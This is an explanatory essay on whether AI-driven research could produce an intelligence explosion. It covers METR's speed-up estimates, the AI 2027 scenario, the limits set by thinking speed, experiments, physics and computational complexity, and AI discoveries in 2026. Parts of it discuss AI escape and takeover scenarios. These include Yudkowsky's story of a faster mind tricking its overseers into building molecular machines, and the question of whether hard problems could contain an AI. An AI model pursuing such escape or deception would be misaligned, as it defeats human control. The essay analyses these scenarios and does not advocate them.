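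This looks more like the effect of a new method than of a loop that keeps getting stronger. Within a few months, developers introduced written reasoning, more training on problems with checkable answers, and more compute for each answer. Epoch's test can't separate their effects. It also doesn't rule out compounding growth, since several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well.

Reasoning models alone probably don't explain METR's finding at Anthropic. They arrived during METR's baseline period, so their early gains are already part of the pace that Anthropic has since roughly doubled. But the training methods behind them have kept improving, which may explain some of the later gains.

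### AI 2027 and other forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, describes a very fast takeoff month by month. In early 2026, AI makes algorithmic progress at the leading company 50% faster. By January 2027 progress has gone from two to three times its normal pace, and in March AI can replace the best human programmers. By September the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were later.

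Mowshowitz says METR's results are several months ahead of this timeline. The figures aren't directly comparable, because *AI 2027* counts only progress in algorithms, while METR's 1.9 also includes the contribution of compute. Assuming AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, Cotra's equation implies that AI would make Anthropic's software progress 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast in October 2026. The scenario has roughly the same figure at the turn of the year, so actual progress would be slightly ahead. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 would give about 1.5 to 1.6, closer to the scenario's figure for early 2026.

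In either case, the data cover only the first part of the scenario, in which AI helps human researchers. The jump from a threefold speed-up to a fiftyfold one within nine months depends on AI taking over the research completely. METR found that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

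Forecasts of when that will change differ widely:

- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more in *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI.
- Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the same date at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.
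- The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027 and could come close to full automation by the end of that year.

Clark and Greenblatt made their forecasts before METR's assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so the assessment surprised even someone who follows the subject closely.

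Forecasters can also overreact to surprises. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, but the comparison is rough because METR has changed the tasks since she made it.

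Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who calls himself a moderate on this question, thinks the culture of the leading companies also distorts expectations. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he argues that their staff were already anxious about AI and that seeing thousands of agents work productively made them more afraid. He notes that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 didn't appear when predicted. This is a reason to give less weight to the mood inside the companies, but it doesn't account for their measurements.

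Surveys reach far more people but go out of date quickly. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some respondents about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "about even chance" of being broadly correct.

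Answers to the 2022 edition's question about superintelligence were more cautious. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level, and 60% within thirty years. So researchers took the feedback loop seriously, but most didn't expect it to produce superintelligence almost immediately. They answered before reasoning models and capable agents existed, and many might answer differently today.

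### One doubling or many?

If METR is right about the cause, AI is already speeding up the development of better AI, which is the first part of the singularity argument. The argument also depends on the much stronger claim that each improvement will speed up the next one enough to keep the process going.

METR compared the average rate of progress before October 2025, about 15 AECI points a year, with the rate since then, about 29. At a steady 29 points a year, the index would rise 87 points over the next three years. If the rate doubled again every year, the index would rise about 400 points. The data so far are compatible with both paths. A straight line on this index already means exponential growth, so a single change to a steeper line wouldn't lead to a mathematical singularity.

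Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the loop can sustain itself if each point on the Epoch index increases research effort by about 15%. If a point on Anthropic's version means about the same, and Cotra's tenfold increase in labour all came during the past year, then labour grew by about 8% per point over 29 points. That is a little over half of what the loop would need, and the shortfall is larger if labour is only one of the inputs to research. As with the earlier estimates, the effect could have been stronger than average in the most recent months.

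METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. A year is too short to say much about a ceiling. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, so it can't show how far AI might get at choosing research directions or at other work that a test can't easily score.

Cotra's argument suggests watching whether AI's help keeps growing. It has to grow just to maintain the new pace, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. If AI's help stayed at tenfold while compute and hiring grew as before, progress at Anthropic would gradually slow again.

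## What faster thinking gains, and what still takes time

The tenfold increase in research labour that Cotra estimated for Anthropic could come from one AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person, or from ten AIs that each think at human speed. Some jobs take the same time either way. Ten teachers can mark a pile of exams as quickly as one who works ten times as fast. But ten people can't finish a game of chess in a tenth of the time, because every move depends on the one before. The singularity argument is mainly about speed, whereas today's AI companies have a far bigger advantage in the number of AIs they can run.

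### How many copies

Chan and colleagues got their figure of 20 million AI researchers by dividing the tokens that OpenAI's chips can produce in a day by the tokens that one researcher's working day requires:

10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

The weaker number is the 500,000 tokens per working day, which Chan and colleagues think could be ten times too high or too low.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), whose own median estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate depends heavily on how one converts tokens into human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI would have about 80 million workers. But on software tasks, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of human work, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.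 Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the brain's gives only about 100,000.

These workers could do only tasks that AI can already do. If an expert-level AI needed ten times as many tokens as today's models, Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million would fall to 2 million. Still, the leading AI companies together have only about 10,000 employees, so even the lowest estimate would be a very large increase.

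### How fast each copy runs

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated that AI models worked 10 to 100 times as fast as humans. They could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. Larger models had made AI slower and better chips had made it faster, so its speed had so far stayed roughly the same.

An AI that writes a 500-word page in 20 seconds is about 40 times as fast as ordinary typing, but only about four times as fast as human thought at 380 words a minute. AI also tends to use more words than a person to solve the same problem. At about 33 tokens a second, which is the same speed, a model needs just over four hours to produce the 500,000 tokens that Chan and colleagues estimate for a day's research. One copy would therefore do a day's research only about twice as fast as a person, even if it never had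 to wait for a program to run. But it could work around the clock and do nearly six days' work every 24 hours, so about 3.5 million copies could do the work of the 20 million researchers.

Much higher speeds are possible. In 2025, specialised chips already ran some smaller models at over a thousand tokens a second. At that rate, a model would do the same day's research in about eight minutes, nearly 60 times as fast as a person.

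A million-fold speed-up is much harder. A model needs the earlier tokens before it can work out the next one, so OpenAI's chips can't put their 10 trillion daily tokens into a single train of thought. If they could, it would run about 14 million times as fast as a person's. To think a million times as fast as a person, a model would have to produce a token every 0.12 microseconds. A large model passes each token through about a hundred layers of arithmetic in sequence, so each layer would have 1.2 nanoseconds. In that time, an ordinary chip completes two or three clock cycles and light travels 36 centimetres.

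On Epoch AI's figures, the arithmetic for thinking at a million times human speed would keep about 18,000 chips busy. They would draw around 13 megawatts, which a large data centre can easily supply. But the chips would have to be extremely close together for signals to arrive in time, and nobody knows how to remove that much heat from such a small space. A very different design might avoid some of this problem. At a thousand times human speed, the problem mostly disappears because each layer of the network has a thousand times as long to finish, so a claim of that speed is far easier to defend.

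Extra copies of an AI can't always make up for a lack of speed. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue that some problems are inherently serial, meaning each step needs the result of the one before. Their examples include mathematical reasoning and physical simulation. A company with millions of copies could work on millions of such problems at once, but it couldn't finish any one of them much sooner.

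### The case for speed

Yudkowsky makes the case for speed in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where geniuses are common, astronomers notice stars brightening and dimming, one every second. The pattern forms a picture. The next picture arrives ten years later, so people have a decade to study each one, and they gradually work out the physics of the world the pictures show. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and Earth's universe is a simulation on their computer.

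Humanity then escapes. People persuade the aliens to connect them to the alien internet, read the aliens' scientific papers and spend about a century solving the alien equivalent of protein folding. They then trick an alien into mixing some proteins that assemble themselves into molecular machines. By then, three days have passed for the aliens since they started talking to humanity, and half a billion years have passed for the humans.

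In the story, the humans stand for an AI and think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, who stand for us. That is far beyond what engineers have reason to expect, so the story isn't a forecast. It is more useful as an illustration of Yudkowsky's view that people learn very little from what they observe compared with what is possible. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one.

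That may be true, but thinking of a theory is different from knowing it is right. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam can detect. Faster thought could have produced the theory centuries earlier, but someone would still have needed better instruments to test it. Even in the story, the humans rely on experiments that the aliens have already done, and they have to wait for alien laboratories to make their proteins.

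Slow-motion film is a more realistic illustration of how faster thinking would help. At a hundredth of normal speed, people on a railway platform seem to stand still. If an AI thinks a hundred times as fast as the person it is talking to, a two-second pause gives it the equivalent of more than three minutes to consider its next sentence. At ten million times, the same pause would be equivalent to over seven months. The extra time to think would be a great advantage in a negotiation or a cyberattack.

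Faster thinking helps less with anything that has to move. Making a drone's pilot think a hundred times as fast doesn't make the drone fly a hundred times as fast, and flying at that speed would take 10,000 times the kinetic energy. An AI that needs a person's help also has to wait for that person to act.

### Thinking and experiment

In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to a scenario much like the end of Yudkowsky's story. In that scenario, an AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to several laboratories and has working nanotechnology within days. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism". He argues that thinking is only part of science, "maybe even a small part". Cells age at the same rate however fast anyone thinks about them, and even physicists a thousand times as clever as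 today's would need a particle collider. Simulations help, but scientists have to check them against real cells and particles, which takes time.

Developments in biology since then support both sides. AlphaFold predicts the structure of most proteins by computation, much as believers in a rapid singularity expected. But it was trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century.

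Kelly also underrates how much people miss in the results they already have. Amodei points out that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. Better thinking could presumably have shortened that delay a good deal.

Nikita Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, applied a version of Kelly's objection to Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence could design deadly molecular machines and get them right without trial and error. Engineers sometimes work very quickly, as when Lockheed designed and built the P-80 fighter in 143 days. But they were improving on a known technology. When people built something really new, it took far longer:

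- 27 years from the Wright brothers' first work to mass-produced aircraft
- 40 years from the theory of relativity to the atomic bomb
- 36 years from the first synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced mRNA vaccine

Sokolsky concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could manage without human hands.

Commenters on the post gave several good replies. Long stretches of those decades passed with few people working on the problem, or while inventors waited for better materials. The atomic bomb is an especially weak example, since it took less than seven years from the discovery of nuclear fission. An AI would also start with the results of every published experiment, and it could choose designs whose behavior is easy to predict. For example, if it isn't sure whether breaking a chemical bond takes 5% more energy than expected, it can design the machine to supply 10% more.

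A commenter on Sokolsky's side replied that engineers have to choose between speed and accuracy when they run simulations. Nvidia, for example, cut one calculation in chip design from three hours to three seconds with an AI system that was 94% accurate. The fast version is very useful for trying out ideas, but a sensible company still runs the slow one before it spends months making the chip. And safety margins protect only against errors the designer has thought of.

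Sokolsky seems right that an AI would need some trial and error to build something as new as molecular machines. His figure of 30 years has much less support, because it depends on the assumption that an AI would need about as many attempts as people did, with similar gaps between them.

### The arithmetic of partial speed-ups

If waiting takes up a share w of a project's time and thinking gets S times as fast, the whole project becomes

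1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/S)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it gets faster. The engineer Karthik Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific progress. If AI makes 40% of the work 90 times as fast, he calculates, the whole gets done only about 65% faster.

The table gives the speed-up of the whole project:

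| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 999 |

If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for physical processes, even infinitely fast thought can speed the project up at most tenfold. So for most projects, it hardly matters whether machines can think a hundred or a million times as fast as people. The difference becomes large only when waiting takes up less than about 1% of the project's original time.

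Amodei suggests treating this as a question in economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots hardly help. He thinks people should likewise ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would add to a particular task. In the first row of the table, the first tenfold increase in thinking speed makes the project 80% faster, but the next adds only about 9%.

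The economist Benjamin Jones models this idea in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, for any field from cancer drugs to software. In his model, the gain depends on the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's law covers the first two but assumes that nobody can work around the bottleneck.

### How better thinking shortens the wait

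The weak point of the argument from Amdahl's law is its assumption that better thinking leaves the experimental work unchanged. Suppose a project takes 20 months, alternating between a month of thinking and a month-long experiment. Infinitely fast thought cuts this to the ten months of experiments. If better thinking also makes half the experiments unnecessary, the project takes five months. If the remaining five experiments can run in two batches, it takes two months, and if a simulation can replace one of the batches, it takes one. That is 20 times as fast as the original project, although Amdahl's law seemed to limit it to twice as fast.

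Running experiments in parallel saves time but takes more experiments. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,024 temperature settings at which a reaction works, and each test takes a week. Testing one setting at a time and halving the range after each result takes ten tests and ten weeks. Running 31 tests at once shortens this to two weeks but takes 62 tests. Finishing in one week takes 1,023 tests, and adding more can't make it any faster. Parallel testing also requires the chemist to list the possible experiments in advance, which can't be done when one result determines what to build for the next.

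Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- the speed of the outside world
- missing data
- systems too chaotic to predict
- laws and other human constraints
- the laws of physics

He expects these to hold AI back a lot at first, and less over time as it finds ways around some of them. For example, a better way to test drugs on cells in a dish might replace months of animal experiments.

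He predicts that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He bases this on his view that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Most also don't depend on each other, so many teams could look for them at once. These arguments are reasonable, but which neglected ideas deserved attention is much easier to see in hindsight. Researchers in the 1990s would have had to pick out CRISPR from many other oddities of bacteria.

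Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Both views can be right if experiments have a fixed minimum length. If a discovery takes three years of experiments that must be done one after another, adding laboratories won't get it finished in one year. Ten years allows three rounds of such work, with as many projects in each round as people can run.

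Several participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, found this far too cautious. One objected that Amodei gives no reason why AI would stay close to the level of the best humans for a decade. Another thought humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold, which would raise the limit set by Amdahl's law by the same factor wherever human hands cause the delay. Amodei expects AI to keep improving, but he thinks the additional intelligence will matter less as other factors increasingly limit progress. The two sides mostly disagree about how fast AI could remove those limits, and there is little evidence on that yet.

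### How many researchers can work at once

The models of an intelligence explosion assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor. With λ = 0.7, for example, replacing 10,000 people with 20 million AI researchers would at first make progress about 200 times as fast. But no research field has grown 2,000-fold in a few years, so nobody has tested the assumption on anything like this scale.

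In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) thinks it implausible that any number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they have to find improvements, build them and test them over several rounds. At any given time, a field can use only so many researchers. The limit depends on what Trammell calls "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and putting the results together. If a company has 20 million AI researchers but can coordinate only 100,000 of them, adding another million won't speed up its research.

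Whether this prevents an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the usual models still hold.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate.

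AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy starts with everything the others know, and it can read their code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

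Chan and colleagues defend large gains by considering the reverse case. If AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers were ten times slower, progress would probably slow dramatically. That is likely, but the gain from having more researchers doesn't have to be as large as the loss from having fewer. In the economists' model of limited compute, with ρ = −0.5, a tenth of the researchers would make research 4.3 times slower, while ten times as many would make it only 2.3 times faster.

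Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he doesn't think anyone can work out its timing from past growth rates alone. He proposes an experiment that AI companies could run today, which would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time and record the group size at which adding agents stops helping.

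### What has sped up so far

Published papers show little sign of faster science. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) analysed a large archive of research papers and found that output per author had risen since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but mostly because groups of co-authors had grown. Papers didn't contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and the theorems had just as many errors. But these counts don't measure changes in how important the results are.

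In August 2026, METR (2026) looked for changes in the rate of discovery. It found that newly discovered software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. Mathematical results were appearing somewhat faster, though they are harder to count, and the discovery of better algorithms had not changed dramatically. The finding on mathematics is already out of date, because AI systems solved a large number of open problems in October and November.

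Machines are particularly well suited to finding vulnerabilities. An AI can read code at any hour, try an attack on its own copy of the program and see within seconds whether it worked. A computer can also check a mathematical proof quickly if someone writes it in a suitable form. When an AI rewrites an old program in a new language, a computer can compare what the two versions do. But quick checking can't fully explain these successes, because many improvements to algorithms are also easy to test. AI's weaker results there are awkward for the idea of an intelligence explosion, which depends on finding better algorithms. However, METR counted only public discoveries, and AI companies have good reasons to keep their best algorithms secret.

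Speed can matter a lot even without much intelligence. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares so quickly that the company lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The losses grew while its staff were still looking for the problem.

### A vaccine, stage by stage

Medicine is at the other extreme, even when everyone is in a hurry. Moderna developed its covid vaccine in less than a year, counting from the day Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus:

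| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking the first batch | 13 January – 24 February | 42 |
| Preparing the first trial | 24 February – 16 March | 21 |
| Testing the vaccine on people | 16 March – 30 November | 259 |
| Review by the US regulator | 30 November – 18 December | 18 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. If it had eliminated every stage except the trials, the programme would have been only about a third faster.

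In the final trial, Moderna gave 30,000 volunteers two injections four weeks apart, then waited for enough of them to catch covid. It could have finished this part sooner with more volunteers, or by infecting people deliberately, which many doctors considered unethical. The regulator also wanted about two months of safety data after the second injection. Amodei argues that approval should have taken about two months instead of nine. Even with a better vaccine design, that would have required people to accept more risk.

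But Moderna could design the vaccine in two days only because researchers had worked on mRNA for decades, often with little support from other scientists. More and better thinking might have saved years during that period, when the main difficulty was recognising a promising idea and working out how to make it safe.

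## What physics and computer science rule out

Most of the delays in Moderna's trials came from biology and from rules that people could change, but no amount of intelligence can change a law of physics or a mathematical theorem. Some of these laws and theorems limit computation itself, such as how many operations a kilogram of matter can perform in a second. Others limit what computation can achieve. Even an infinitely fast machine can't forecast the weather years ahead from imperfect measurements, or win a game from a lost position against an opponent who plays correctly.

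The limits on computation itself rule out literally unlimited power, but they are so far above anything people or machines do now that they hardly matter in practice. The limits on what computation can achieve are closer to everyday life and matter more.

### How much can matter compute?

Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it does something it can't undo, such as erasing a bit. The usual form of the rule is

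minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An online notebook entry, *Landauer's Principle* (2016), describes the result as somewhat disputed, but most physicists accept it.

A high-end AI chip uses roughly half a trillionth of a joule for each arithmetic operation. If each operation erases a thousand bits, which is a rough guess, the chip uses more than 100,000 times Landauer's minimum. That leaves room for about 17 more doublings in efficiency.

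Seventeen doublings would take machines far past the brain. A common rough estimate is that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts. If each operation erased a thousand bits at Landauer's minimum energy, 20 watts would power the arithmetic of about 7,000 brains, and a one-gigawatt data centre could power that of about 350 billion.

Speed has a limit too. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann used quantum mechanics to argue that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle, but a better argument gives a similar answer. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), started from a theorem that a system with energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another (ħ is the reduced Planck constant). If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer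 becomes usable energy, it can perform

2mc²/πħ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

This is four times Bremermann's figure. In a volume of one litre, the computer could store about 10³¹ bits.

The memory of Lloyd's machine would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. If the machine made one error in every ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd thinks a computer made of ordinary matter, with one bit per atomic nucleus, might still reach 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

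Today's chips perform very roughly 10¹⁸ operations a second on single bits, about 109 doublings short of Lloyd's upper limit. At one doubling a month, an intelligence explosion would reach that limit in nine years, so exponential growth can't continue for long even with limits this generous. But an AI that stopped after a third of those doublings would have hardware billions of times as fast as ours.

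### Counting through every key

Cryptography is a good place to see what physical limits do and don't protect. A 256-bit key is a string of 256 zeros and ones, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 10⁷⁷. Suppose an attacker with a perfectly efficient computer at room temperature counts through them all, erasing only one bit per key:

1.16 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules

The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. The attacker would need its entire output for nearly 3 × 10²² years, about two trillion times the age of the universe, just to count through the keys without testing any of them.

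The energy needed depends heavily on the length of the key. Counting through every 128-bit key, with the same energy per key, would take less than 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year. Testing the keys would take thousands of times more energy, but a civilisation that could collect all of the Sun's light would gather that much in a fraction of a second.

Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, so even the 256-bit figure isn't an absolute limit. Lloyd describes Charles Bennett's 1973 proof that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps, which in principle needn't give off heat. Landauer agreed, writing in *Information Is Physical* (1991) that there is no unavoidable minimum energy use per step. At Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter, a reversible computer with the mass of the Earth would still take about 60,000 years to count through the keys.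 At his upper limit it would take 36 seconds, but that would require a planet-sized computer made of plasma, which nobody knows how to build.

Quantum computers would help less than many people expect. They can't solve hard problems instantly by trying every answer in parallel, as Aaronson notes at the top of the blog where he published *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), a post about recent AI discoveries. The best general method, Grover's algorithm, reduces the number of steps to roughly its square root. Finding a 256-bit key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps, most of which have to happen in sequence, or about 10²² years at a billion steps a second.

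All of these calculations assume that the attacker has to try the keys one by one. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculated that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so nothing could have examined them all. Programs still play Go far better than people, because playing well doesn't require examining every position.

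Ciphers may also have shortcuts, and AI has started to find some. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers working with a Claude model found a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a slightly better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) notes that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it, because it recovers keys for a weaker version of the scheme within hours.

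The findings of December 2026 are more serious. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that both companies had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptography that keeps the internet secure. The flaws had always been present in the underlying mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and haven't published their methods. They say the findings don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

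Outsiders can't yet tell how large the shortcut is. In *What AI math is like* (2026), the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin mentions a rumoured attack on elliptic curves, a common basis for digital signatures, that would take about the cube root of n steps, where n measures the size of the curve. The best known general attack takes about the square root. For a typical 256-bit curve, the number of steps would fall by a factor of about seven trillion, from 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁸⁵. Buterin thinks such an attack would still be extremely expensive. But if the rumour is true, one new idea would speed up the attack more than 40 doublings of computer speed would.

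### Problems that stay hard

Some people think mathematics protects us better than physics does. Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. If each extra city doubles the time the best method takes, a computer a million times as fast can handle only 20 more cities in the same time. A computer at Lloyd's upper limit could handle about 109 more cities than today's chips can.

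The travelling salesman problem is one of many that computer scientists call *NP-complete*. A computer can easily check a proposed answer to these problems (here, a route shorter than some given length), but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case. An efficient method for any of them would solve them all, and would prove that P, the class of problems that computers can solve efficiently, equals NP, the class whose answers they can check efficiently. Most experts believe no such method exists.

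Naam used this kind of difficulty to argue against a rapid takeoff in a 2014 essay. He noted that chemists had trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still found molecules hard to simulate. Designing a mind might be similarly hard. He calculated that if the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence being designed, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That successor would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so the intelligence explosion would end there.

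Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that the earlier version of Naam's model can't be right, since the AI could always copy itself and get a successor that was just as intelligent. A later version avoids that problem. In it, intelligence keeps rising but approaches a limit, because each further gain takes more computing power and the supply is fixed. Branwen objects to the assumption of a fixed supply. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, a hundred times the computing power still gives ten times the intelligence. We can't use complexity theory to determine whether the AI could get that much computing power, or how soon.

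Branwen also disputes the broader argument that AI will face the same limits as people and so be only slightly better than them. Complexity theory mostly describes the worst case, and practical problems are often much easier. Programs routinely find exact solutions to problems of a type that is intractable in the worst case, including some with more than a million variables.

An AI can also accept an answer that is nearly right. When Branwen was writing, the largest travelling salesman problem anyone had solved exactly had 85,900 cities, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one. Approximation also worked for protein folding, one of Naam's examples. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without simulating every atom.

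Sometimes the best approach is to change the problem. If a robot can't find its way around a warehouse as well as a person can, the owner can put barcodes on the floor instead of improving the robot's vision.

Finally, small advantages add up. By Branwen's figures, the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his best. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Brains show the same pattern on a larger scale. A cat has eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't obviously eleven times as clever. Humans have 113 times as many as a cat. Although the returns presumably diminished at each step, the difference was enough for humans to take over the planet.

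These replies seem decisive against the claim that complexity keeps AI close to the human level. They work less well when an opponent chooses the problem. A delivery company can accept a route that is 0.05% too long, but a decryption key with one wrong bit is useless. Cryptographers also look for problems that are hard in typical cases as well as the worst ones. Even then, an attacker may be able to avoid solving the hard problem. Branwen lists ways the US National Security Agency got around encryption without breaking it, such as stealing keys and tampering with computers while they were being shipped.

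*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 paper from the investment firm Pebblebed, makes the opposite case. It argues that hard problems will limit any AI, however intelligent, and that people could use such problems to build barriers around it. It also reports that serious people mostly don't expect AI to defeat cryptography. The weakness of this argument is that problems are usually called hard because many capable people have looked for a fast method and failed. Their failure is good evidence that other people will fail too, but it may be poor evidence about a system much better at mathematics.

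### What AI found in 2026

OpenAI's results in theoretical computer science provide a test of how reliable such beliefs are. One example is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The obvious method takes about n² operations for n samples. The *fast Fourier transform*, published in 1965, takes about n log n, and for sixty years nobody beat it by more than a constant factor.

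In October 2026 OpenAI's AI found a slightly faster method, though Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, stressed that it was faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense". In late November the AI found roughly the fewest operations needed, which *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) gives as about n√(log n). This limit applies to any method that builds up the answer by repeatedly adding two numbers with chosen weights, including the 1965 method. A computer has checked the proof.

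With a million samples, and leaving out constant factors, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| Obvious method | 1 trillion |
| Fast Fourier transform (1965) | 20 million |
| Proved minimum (2026) | 4.5 million |

The 1965 method made the calculation 50,000 times as fast. For signals of this size, even a far more intelligent AI could speed it up by at most another factor of four or five, unless it used faster chips or took advantage of a special kind of signal, such as one that contains only a few frequencies.

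Matrix multiplication matters more for self-improvement, because neural networks spend most of their running time on it. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. Many researchers expected the true minimum to be close to n², which is about as long as it takes to write the matrices down. Aaronson reports that OpenAI has proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows, again ignoring constant factors, that means a billion steps, compared with a trillion for the textbook method and 100 million if the exponent were 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the result as ending a conjecture that had guided the field for decades.

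Linear programming produced one result in each direction. It involves finding the best combination of quantities under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops from several warehouses. Mathematicians had known efficient methods since 1979, but the number of steps could grow with the number of digits in the data. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, a post from November 2026, Huiberts explains that OpenAI's new algorithm removes this dependence. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm, which they call *strongly polynomial*, for decades.

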